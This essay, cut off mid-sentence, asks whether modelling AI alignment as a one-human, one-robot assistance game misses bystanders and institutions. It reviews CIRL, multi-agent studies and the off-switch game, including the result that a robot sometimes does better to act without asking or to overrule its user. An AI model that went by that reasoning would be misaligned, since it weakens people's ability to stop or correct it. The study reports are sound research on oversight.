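# Abstraction traps in framing AI alignment as a two-agent problem

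## The two-agent model and the five abstraction traps

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend or in line with their values. Much of the formal work uses a model with two decision-makers, a human who knows what she wants and a machine that must learn it. Defenders consider this two-agent model a sensible starting point, but critics say it repeats errors that scholars first named in research on fair machine learning. Those scholars drew on science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and social arrangements shape one another. Defenders and critics disagree about what a proof about two agents can establish once the machine operates among many other people.

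Suppose a small robot carries shopping home for its owner. It learns from her behaviour that she wants it close by, hates waiting, and prefers that it keep to the smooth strip by the kerb because the cobbles rattle the eggs. One afternoon she stops to talk to a friend, and the robot waits beside her on a kerb ramp, blocking the only place nearby where a man in a wheelchair can get out of the traffic. The robot has understood its owner correctly, but its designers never included the man in the problem they set it.

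The blocked ramp has happened in practice. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research in which people with motor disabilities described delivery robots on pavements, including one that kept a wheelchair user from getting off the street. CBS News' *West Hollywood man with cerebral palsy voices concerns after collision* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Serve Robotics robot cut across Mark Chaney-Gay as he tried to pass it on his scooter in West Hollywood, braked, and collided with him. He was unhurt. The company said that its system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and giving way to them had instead put the robot in his path. Leaving passers-by out of the model can cause such failures, but Serve's engineers had included them and the robot still collided with one.

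### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the owner and her robot what has become their standard mathematical form. The title (CIRL for short) refers to inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of working out from someone's behaviour what reward she is pursuing. Later papers prefer the name assistance game: a game in which a human and a robot share one reward function whose parameter only the human knows. Formally it is a two-player Markov game, which means that play moves from state to state and that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and on what the players do in it. The definition is a list of parts,

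$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle,$$

and each part has a plain reading on the pavement.

- $S$ is the set of world states. One state fixes where the owner, the robot, the shopping and everything else in the street are at a given moment.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. She can walk, stop, point or push the robot aside, and it can roll, turn or wait.
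- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the transition rule, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the present state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, $\theta$, is the true one: it encodes what the human wants, it stays the same throughout the game, and only she observes it.
- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward function, which turns a state, a pair of actions and a value of $\theta$ into a number. Both players receive the same number.
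- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters that both players know.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

Play begins with a draw from $P_0$, which settles the starting state and $\theta$. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions, collect the reward and see what the other one did; then $T$ supplies the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$ and on everything that has happened so far. The robot's can depend only on past states and actions, and since the rewards are not in that history, the robot earns a score it cannot read. What it can learn about $\theta$ it has to learn from her behaviour. The aim is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total

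$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The shared reward does most of the work here. Because the robot gains exactly when the human gains, she has a reason to teach and it has a reason to learn, though nobody wrote teaching or learning into the game as goals. This also separates the model from an earlier one by Fern and colleagues, the hidden-goal decision process of 2014, in which the human was part of the robot's environment. In the 2016 version she is a player, and may give up a little reward now to show the robot something useful. (The paper also proves that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single agent.)

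Three later papers change the details considerably but keep one human and one assistant. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) let $\theta$ be any information that encodes the shared goal, such as the tests a piece of code should pass, and built a version in the block-building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), the robot sees the human's action before it chooses its own. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human's preference can change from one round to the next.

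The two-agent model leaves out the man in the wheelchair, the friend, the firm that made the robot, and the city that owns the pavement. They can enter it indirectly in two ways. A modeller can put the man into $S$ and $T$, as an object whose movements the transition rule describes, much as it would describe a rolling bin. The modeller can also include him through $\theta$, if the owner happens to care about him.

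Suppose that waiting on the ramp saves the owner 20 seconds and delays the man by 60, and that the reward is minus her delay minus $\theta$ times his. Staying put is then the better action whenever $60\theta < 20$, or $\theta < 1/3$. A robot that correctly infers $\theta = 0.2$ will block the ramp, and its behaviour will be optimal in the full technical sense. The reward counts the man's delay only at the weight the owner gives it. In the model, he has no action set, no reward of his own, and no preferences for the robot to learn about.

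Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start by saying that a helpful system must align its values "with those of the humans in its environment", but their definition includes only one human. Although they mention a robot that serves a group of people with competing objectives as one possible extension, the paper's formal results are about one human and one robot.

### Abstraction, and where fairness lives

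Computing depends on leaving things out, so a model that leaves people out is not necessarily a mistake. A programmer who calls a sorting routine needs to know that it returns the same list in order, but she can ignore how it does so and where the list came from. Computer scientists call this abstraction, and large software would be nearly impossible to build without it. They treat a component as a black box, describe it by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and state its desirable properties in those terms alone.

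Researchers in fair machine learning had been treating fairness like any other desirable property of a black box, by defining it mathematically and then building a model that satisfied the definition. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) objected to this general method, though they had done such work themselves and thought most individual papers in the field were excellent on their own terms. They argued that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and that a predictive model is one tool inside such a system. Calling the tool fair apart from the system around it is a category error, or in their phrase an abstraction error.

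They explain the point through three frames, each with a wider boundary than the one before. In the algorithmic frame, a developer has chosen how to represent the data and label the outcomes, and asks only how accurately the algorithm predicts those labels on the training data and on new data of the same kind. Fairness cannot be defined here because the frame doesn't include who the data are about. The data frame adds the inputs and outputs themselves, so a researcher can ask whether the labels reflect past prejudice or whether error rates differ by race. Most research on fair machine learning worked at this level. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that use the model's output, so their decisions become part of the analysis.

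A sociotechnical system here means a technology together with the people, organizations and rules that make it work as it does. Delivery robots are part of one. Pennsylvania law classes them as pedestrians, so drivers must yield to them at crossings, and the robots must yield to people on foot and cyclists. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, police cited Carolyn Marvin for disorderly conduct after she refused to let an Uber Eats robot pass. She had spent months obstructing the robots in protest. Whether a meal arrives on time in Philadelphia therefore depends on the law, the police and protesters like Marvin as well as the navigation software.

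The boundary drawn around a system determines what one can guarantee about it. An end-to-end guarantee concerns the final outcomes of the whole system rather than the output of one component. Selbst and colleagues illustrate the difference with the risk scores that American courts use before trial.

At arraignment, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on a promise to return, release him on bail, or keep him in jail. In many courts, the judge sees a risk score from a model that predicts whether the defendant will miss later hearings, and sometimes whether he will commit another crime in the meantime. The tool's developer may guarantee that if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below a given percentage. But judges decide the treatment, and in most jurisdictions the score is only a recommendation, which they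 follow inconsistently. Some defer to it too much, some depart from it in biased ways, and some ignore it.

Suppose there are 100 defendants in each of two groups. The tool rates 30 people in group A and 32 in group B as high risk, and another 20 in A and 35 in B as medium risk. The developer correctly guarantees that the groups' high-risk rates will differ by no more than five percentage points.

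| What the judge does | Detained in A | Detained in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detains everyone with a high rating | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Releases half of those with a high rating, in each group alike | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| Detains those with a medium rating too | 50 | 67 | 17 |
| Releases 12 people with a high rating in A and 2 in B | 18 | 30 | 12 |

The ratings are the same in every row, and the developer's claim about them stays correct throughout. In the second row the judge disregards the tool half the time and the gap stays small, so a judge's discretion need not ruin the guarantee. In the third she has in effect moved the threshold to a point the guarantee never covered. In the fourth she keeps the threshold but makes her exceptions mostly for one group. Nothing inside the tool shows which row a given courtroom is in. The frame has to include a model of the judge's decisions to determine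 that, as Selbst and colleagues say.

### The five traps

They call what went wrong with the score the framing trap, which is the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is to hold. Every model omits nearly everything, so whether an omission is a framing trap depends on what is claimed for the model. The developer who says "these ratings differ by at most five in a hundred" has modelled everything her claim is about. She, or the court that buys the tool, falls into the trap by saying that detention will be fair. A critic therefore has to show both what was claimed for the model and what it leaves out.

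Selbst and colleagues advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an institution or the possibility that a human acts on the output, and stating the guarantee with an explicit account of which parts the model includes. They concede that including the entire network of people and things around a tool would throw away the benefits of abstraction. They leave open how much of the surroundings is enough, and it is hard to see how a general rule could settle it.

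The portability trap is the failure to understand that a solution designed for one social setting may mislead, be inaccurate or do harm in another. Programmers learn early that good code is reusable, and machine learning makes reuse look natural because it sorts problems by the type of task. Predicting who will commit another crime, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification tasks, so one improved classifier seems to work for all three. Some researchers went further and designed a "fair wrapper" to fit around any classifier. But the same kind of error can have very different consequences in different settings. A false positive may only lead to an extra interview when an employer is screening job applications, but it may keep someone in jail when it occurs in a pretrial score.

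A smaller change of setting can also cause problems. Two courts that do the same kind of work may differ enough in their local concerns that a tool which is fair in one is unfair in the other. Machine learning has techniques for moving a model between settings, but these represent a setting as a statistical distribution of features and labels, and Selbst and colleagues think this leaves out too much of what changes. As an example from outside computing, they cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers developed in France and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how a village might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

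Avoiding the framing trap makes a model less portable. Designers draw the frame too narrowly partly because they want portable code. A designer who instead builds the habits of a particular court into her model ends up with one that fits that court and perhaps no other.

The formalism trap is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which no formula can settle because it can depend on procedure and context and remain politically disputed. For example, firing someone because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal, but a measure based only on outcomes gives the same result for both.

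The ripple effect trap is the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters. A judge who sees scores every day may start to defer to them or resent a private company's influence in her courtroom. Either reaction makes the court different from the one the developers studied.

The solutionism trap is the failure to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. A team that starts with a risk score and keeps improving it never considers whether the court should simply release people charged with non-violent crimes, which would remove much of the need for a score.

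### From "fair" to "aligned"

Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) have already applied the five traps to AI safety research in *AI Development for the Public Interest*. Whether the same reasoning holds when "aligned" replaces "fair" is a separate question, and the case against the two-agent model depends on it.

At first glance, the parallel is close. The guarantee on the risk score depended on a condition, "use these thresholds". The optimality of a policy pair in an assistance game likewise depends on both players following their half of the pair, the prior over $\theta$ being right, and the transition rule describing the actual street. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it clearly infeasible in reality to program both actors to follow a coordinated policy. So the owner is in roughly the same position as the judge, free to do something other than what the guarantee assumes, even when no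 one else is on the street.

There is also reason to doubt the parallel with fairness. Fairness, at least in the pretrial case, compares how a system treats different people, so a model with only one person in it cannot represent it. Alignment may not require such a comparison. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates two senses of the word. In the first, a system is misaligned when it departs from a target that somebody specified, such as a user's intentions, whether or not any harm results. This sense requires only a system and a target, which one human can supply. In the second, harm to individuals or to society can itself count as misalignment, so a model has to include everybody the system affects.

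Großmann prefers to fix the target in advance, because in hindsight one can call almost any bad outcome unintended. He nevertheless cites Selbst and colleagues and reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that researchers usually treat alignment as a property of an individual system, and that this property does not compose: aligned systems can form a harmful collective, and an aligned collective can still do damage when it interacts with institutions and changing incentives. His evidence comes mostly from experiments with groups of AI agents. These experiments use several different notions of alignment, and he grants that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so they make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

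Much of the disagreement arises because people use "aligned" in different senses. In the first sense, the shopping robot on the ramp is aligned with its owner even though it is a nuisance to the man in the road, and a two-agent model is sufficient. The second sense also takes the man into account, so a theorem about only the owner and her robot doesn't settle whether the robot is aligned.

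## The case for starting with one human and one robot

Defenders of the two-agent model can grant all of that and still begin with the owner and her robot. They mainly argue that a method that fails with one human will fail with many. If a robot can't work out what a single cooperative owner wants, it is unlikely to do better once strangers with other wishes arrive. Success with one person, however, proves little about success with a crowd. The argument also has exceptions, because if ten people want the same thing and each signals it badly, a robot may learn from all ten what it couldn't learn from any one of them.

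Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues come closest to stating this defence in print in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). They compare their two-player game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of messier situations that might involve "many humans, many machines", deception and physical coercion. At the extreme, they suggest, the human could represent the whole human race and the robot all AI systems. They expect their main insight to carry over to these larger games, but this is a conjecture, since they leave adding a second human to future work.

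The other argument for starting small is that assumptions are easier to see in a small model. In their paper on the assistance game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to find a false assumption. A woman makes two items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch alone. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each.

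Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. If only her own output counted, her best choice would be two staples, worth 1.02, compared with 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that assumes she is maximizing her own score will conclude that she prefers staples by some unknown margin and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will conclude that she is indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), but the robot expects her to do so only when $\theta$ is exactly 0.5.

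Much of inverse reinforcement learning had assumed that people demonstrate a task as if nobody were learning from them. The example proves that a sensible user will sometimes break that assumption, and readers can check the proof by hand. This behavior would be much harder to spot in a model that also included the firm, the city and the passers-by.

### What a shared payoff buys

Planning for two decision-makers with different information is very hard in general, because each has to reason about what the other has seen and will conclude from it. Computer scientists call the cooperative version a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. An ordinary POMDP, in which a single agent plans without seeing the full state, is still difficult but much easier to solve.

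An assistance game reduces to a single-agent problem because $\theta$ is the only private information. The reduction introduces a coordinator who knows everything both players know, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. The human then takes the action the rule assigns to her own $\theta$.

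Take the owner on the kerb ramp, and suppose that the weight she puts on the other man's delay is either 0.2 or 0.6. The coordinator's rule might be "at 0.2, keep talking; at 0.6, point to the wall". If she points, the coordinator knows that her weight is 0.6 and can send the robot to the wall. In general, if the coordinator issues a rule $\delta$ and then sees the action $a^H$, the belief $b(\theta)$ becomes

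$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\mathbb{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H],$$

which means that it drops every value of $\theta$ that would have led to a different action and rescales the rest.

The coordinator is a single agent with a hidden state, the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, some policy for the coordinator gets the same total reward. Some optimal pair therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

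The shared payoff gives the coordinator one number to maximize. If there were several principals who wanted different things, someone would first have to decide how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator has to consider $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, each in combination with each of the robot's $|A^R|$ actions. With only 4 human actions and 10 values of $\theta$, there are $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, rules, and an eleventh value of $\theta$ would multiply that number by four.

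Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around this. A Bellman update is the step in which a planner works out the value of a plan from the values of whatever comes next. Their idea was that the human already knows everything, including $\theta$. Once the planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action directly and has no need to try out every rule. Let $\sigma$ be a robot plan that begins with $a^R$ and continues with the plan $v(a^H)$ if she plays $a^H$. Its value in state $s$, which now includes $\theta$, is

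$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s').$$

The maximum over her four actions replaces the million rules, so the planner chooses only among the robot's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

The paper tests the update on a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, the older exact method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.111. With four recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the game with six in about a third of a second. These problems are still tiny, and the paper acknowledges that the real world remains far off.

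Solving the games also showed how optimal players behave. In one case, a woman who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Adding an ingredient that sandwiches and soup share could confuse the robot, and she would have started on the tomatoes if she had wanted soup, so the robot correctly takes her waiting to mean a sandwich. Pairs that played this way always made the right dish, but they failed up to half the time when she acted as if the robot weren't learning from her.

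The new update also relaxes the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Her choices can be noisy, as long as their probabilities depend on how good each action really is for her given what the robot will do next. This excludes someone who misjudges the robot's next move. In simulations with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she did so noisily. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she was noisy. Success therefore depends a good deal on whether real people teach, and the paper's only evidence that they do is encouraging signs from a pilot study it calls very preliminary.

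### When a robot should leave its off switch alone

The best-known result from the two-agent approach concerns a robot that can disable its own off switch. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the user decide whether to stop it. Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −6 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

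| What the robot does | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −6 | 3.6 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a rational user | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring wins because she stops the action exactly when it would hurt her. The robot's incentive to defer, written $\Delta$, is the gap between deferring and the better of the other two options. With $U$ for the action's worth to her,

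$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\ \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\} = \min\{6,\ 2.4\} = 2.4.$$

The theorem states that if the user is rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The set-up also assumes that the robot maximizes her utility, that she knows whether the action is good for her, and that asking her does not itself reduce her utility. $U$ is the action's value to her alone, so a bystander's loss counts only to the extent that she cares about it.

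The rationality condition matters a great deal. Suppose she makes the wrong call with probability $\varepsilon$ whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth $6 - 8.4\varepsilon$, which falls below the 3.6 from acting at once when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 2/7. A robot that expects her to err more often than that should act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. They also prove that a robot certain of her preferences has reason to defer only if it thinks she is perfectly rational, and otherwise does better to overrule her. So the safety of the design depends on the robot being uncertain enough, and the theorem doesn't show how to build a robot with the right uncertainty.

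Later work found more conditions without adding players. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that five statistics determine what the robot will do, for any belief and any pattern of human error. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the user can see whether the action is good. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. Running modern code on the old version crashes her computer. If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to stop it whenever she is on the old version, which also blocks old code that would have worked. It can therefore be optimal for the assistant to act without asking in some cases, even though the user is perfectly rational.

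The off-switch result looked general in 2016. Researchers found its limits by changing one assumption at a time in a game small enough to solve by hand, which counts in favour of starting small. Those limits also show that the result was already fragile with one human and one robot, before anyone added a third agent.

### Larger games

For years, the obvious complaint was that only toy assistance games could be solved. Earlier experiments had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to answer this complaint by building a Minecraft game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. The goal $\theta$ is a house, given as a grid of blocks that only the human can see. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment.

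A standard reinforcement learning algorithm did badly here. The assistant didn't know the goal, so early in training it mostly placed blocks in the wrong spots and learned to build almost nothing. The researchers got slightly better results by rewarding it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

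Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the human's goal from acting on that prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's search needs the score and the result of each move, but in an assistance game both depend on things the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero's network therefore also predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and the search uses these predictions instead.

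In simulation, they compared it with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, a method that resembles the supervised stage of chatbot training. The simulated builder was the same throughout.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

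Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and with a human expert, without being told which was which. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked that when they corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the rest.

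This is good evidence that huge goal spaces are no longer a barrier in themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots, because it didn't fit the game. They also simplified the problem by first fixing a model of how people build, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people, and then training the best assistant for that model. This matters for the theory because the human is again part of the environment, as in the hidden-goal model of 2014, and teaches only as much as the recorded players happened to. AssistanceZero therefore looks for a good reply to one simulated builder, not for the optimal pair of policies that the 2016 theorems describe.

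In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solved a narrow class of assistance games exactly. In their example, a half-finished stack of blocks can become either of two shapes. One shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

Suppose she wants both blocks at the side, and the robot initially gives that shape a probability of 0.2. She puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape might have done the same half the time, so a robot that takes her action literally raises its probability only to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 1/3$. It still thinks the other shape is more likely, and puts its block on top. If she starts on top instead, it puts its block at the side, and she gets the wrong shape again. She can't get the shape she wants, however rational the robot believes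 her to be. This happens whenever the starting probability is below 1/3.

Their remedy is for the robot to reason one round further. A person who wanted the other shape and knew how a literal robot would respond would do best to start on top, since that leaves no doubt. So a block at the side must mean that she wants both there, and the robot becomes certain after a single move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit where both players are fully rational, this extra round gives an optimal pair of policies for games they call action-separable. In such a game, each goal has at least one signalling action of its own, which the human can take without any loss. The running time is proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$. For 10 goals and 4 actions per player, this product is 160, compared with millions of combinations in the original reduction.

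But that game isn't in the class, because the human has only four actions and can't give each of the ten goals its own signal. The Minecraft game is far outside the class for the same reason, with 20,000 actions for $10^{400}$ goals. The paper leaves goals that share a signal to future work. Its validation consists of calculations on the two-shape example, and it reports no human participants.

### Two replies to the critics

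The progress so far concerns only the owner, and critics will point out that the man in the wheelchair is still in the road. Defenders can reply that $\theta$ can include the owner's concern for other people. If she minds the man's delay enough, a robot that has learned this will move off the ramp. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on the assistance game and the off switch, also discusses the case of many humans in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

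The reply is correct about what the mathematics can express, but how the man is treated still depends on whose robot he meets. If the robot's owner has never had to choose between her own time and a stranger's, its belief about how much she values strangers' time is still the prior its designers chose.

Defenders can also quote the critics. Selbst and colleagues say that their minimal boundary, with one technical and one social element, still allows "some tractability", and they accept "a possibility of human action" as the social element. An assistance game meets this minimum on a literal reading. It has a robot and a human who acts, and it models how she responds to the robot, whereas the developer of the risk score did not model how the judge would respond to the score.

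Suppose a court replaced the risk score with an assistant that plays an assistance game with the judge. Her decisions are now part of the model. If she is the judge who releases 12 high-risk defendants from one group and only 2 from the other, an assistant that learns $\theta$ from her decisions will either treat the pattern as noise or conclude that she wants it and help her produce it. One human is enough of a social element to support a guarantee that the judge gets what she wants, but a guarantee about how the court treats defendants would require the model to include more, such as the defendants' own interests or the law on how a judge may treat them.

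## The case that the two-agent frame is an error

An assistant that helps a biased judge get what she wants is aligned with the judge. The critics object when researchers call such an assistant "aligned" without saying with whom.

Andrus and colleagues made an early version of this objection, and they were close to the work they criticized. Three of the five were at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had devised the assistance game, and one of those three belonged to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety laboratory. Their paper compares AI safety with fair machine learning and with human-in-the-loop autonomy, the engineering of robots and control systems that operate around people.

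Andrus and colleagues regard all three fields as attempts to escape the framing trap. Older AI researchers took the objective as given and studied how well a system pursued it. AI safety researchers ask whether the objective is the one people intended, which brings at least one person into the frame. But Andrus and colleagues think the frame is sometimes still too narrow. Their example here comes from fair machine learning, where researchers may treat a loan decision like a decision about pretrial detention.

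More generally, they complain that formal work in AI safety tends to start from an objective and perfectly rational agents, and that the field's wider inquiry into society rarely goes beyond catastrophes that threaten human survival. Automated cars change traffic and roads, for instance, and most technical researchers add those changes to their models without asking whether such cars should dominate transport. The paper is a survey meant to improve graduate teaching, and it doesn't test any particular theorem.

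Andrus and colleagues make their sharpest point in a parenthesis, where they say that some formal models in AI safety, such as the assistance game, can serve both as mechanism design and as an interface between user and robot. In mechanism design, a branch of economics, a designer picks an outcome and then writes rules that give people an incentive to bring it about, as in an auction. They think students should be able to notice when one piece of work is meant to do both, but they don't develop the example.

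If the assistance game is an interface, $\theta$ is a message from the owner, and the test is whether the robot understood it. The sixteen people who built Minecraft houses with AssistanceZero could judge that. If the game is a mechanism, its incentives are supposed to produce good outcomes, so it has to include everyone whose conduct affects those outcomes. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, describe what this could mean for automated cars: a designer would model the entire roadway and set incentives for all its users. The equations for one owner and one robot are the same on both readings, so it is easy to mistake a proof about the interface for a proof about the whole roadway.

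Dean and colleagues also say that AI safety researchers judge a model by whether it represents every human concern as an uncertainty that the machine can learn about. This is attractive because the designer needn't decide which values are at stake, since the machine will learn them by watching people. But then she also never has to list the people whose values are at stake, and making that list is how she would have noticed that the man in the wheelchair was missing.

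*Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a rough count of how seldom the field studies deployment. Of the 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers it classified from 2020 to 2025, 93.8% use automated metrics, about 1% study people, and 0.8% draw on deployed systems. Most of these papers have nothing to do with assistance games (the largest group tries to explain the inner workings of models), so the count supports the complaint about the field better than the complaint about the two-agent model.

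### Aligned for whom?

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may have other aims or know things the principal doesn't. LaCroix treats the AI system as the agent and says that misalignment can arise along three axes. The shopping robot can fail on any one of them while doing well on the other two.

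| Axis | What can go wrong | The shopping robot |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The formal objective differs from what the principal wants | It stays as close to its owner as it can, when she cares more about the eggs |
| Information | The principal can't see, check or predict what the system does | It wants to protect the eggs but can't recognize cobbles under snow, and she sends it out without knowing that |
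| Principals | The people involved want different things | It does what she wants, she can check that it does, and it blocks the ramp |

Each row describes a possible robot, which shows that success on one axis doesn't guarantee success on another. LaCroix means only that the axes can be separated in analysis. In practice they interact, as in predictive policing. A police force wants less crime, but its model learns from arrests, which partly reflect where officers have already been. People in heavily policed areas have the least access to the model and the least chance to correct it, so in effect they stop counting as principals. Progress on one axis can even cause trouble on another, since an objective becomes harder to write down as more people get a say in it.

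LaCroix places the assistance game on the information axis. That seems right, although the missing information is on the opposite side from the usual economic case, in which an employer often can't see what her employee is doing. The 2016 game assumes that the human sees every state and action, while the robot doesn't know what she wants. The partially observable off-switch game removes some of the human's information, but it still has only one human. Because the assistance game has a single principal, it doesn't cover conflict on the third axis.

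This is why LaCroix asks "for whom". A robot that stays on the ramp saves the owner 20 seconds and delays the man by 60. If she gives little weight to his delay, the robot is aligned with her but misaligned with him, so calling it "aligned" is ambiguous unless we specify with whom.

LaCroix goes further and says that complete alignment, for all relevant principals at once, is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems, and that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake. I think that no theorem supports this and that the example suggests a weaker conclusion.

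Nobody can fully satisfy two people who want incompatible things, but the two could still agree on a standard, such as the least total delay, and the robot would then have to move. LaCroix prefers to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. He expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread more widely, and affect more varied people, though he says this is not a formal theorem. He places AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, near the easy end because its target is narrow and few people have a direct stake in it.

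### Does alignment compose?

Großmann says that alignment does not compose, so one cannot check each system separately and then trust them all together. The most detailed evidence he cites comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

Researchers gave the same tasks to a single language model and to a team of its copies with different roles. Ten tasks were to write business proposals in situations where a US federal agency had acted against a real company, such as a bank seeking higher profits. The other two were to write software, one program to recommend news and one to decide which patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single model on the business goal but worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant following the constitution that Anthropic trains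 Claude on. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single model's 0.72.

The single model's more frequent refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap. The transcripts suggest two other causes. Agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, tended to drop concerns that a model handling the whole task would raise. When an agent did object, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

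The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how much lower a team scored on ethics than a single model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Loss with Opus 4.1 | Loss with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

Defenders of starting small can point to the first two rows, where a better individual model nearly removed the problem, but critics can point to the last row, where the single model and the team both improved and the gap between them stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT models showed differences in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, good behaviour by one model doesn't carry over to a team.

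De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of tasks. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group, told it what all the others thought, and asked which of two opinions it supported. For nearly all the models and topics they tried, the chance of its choosing the first opinion fitted

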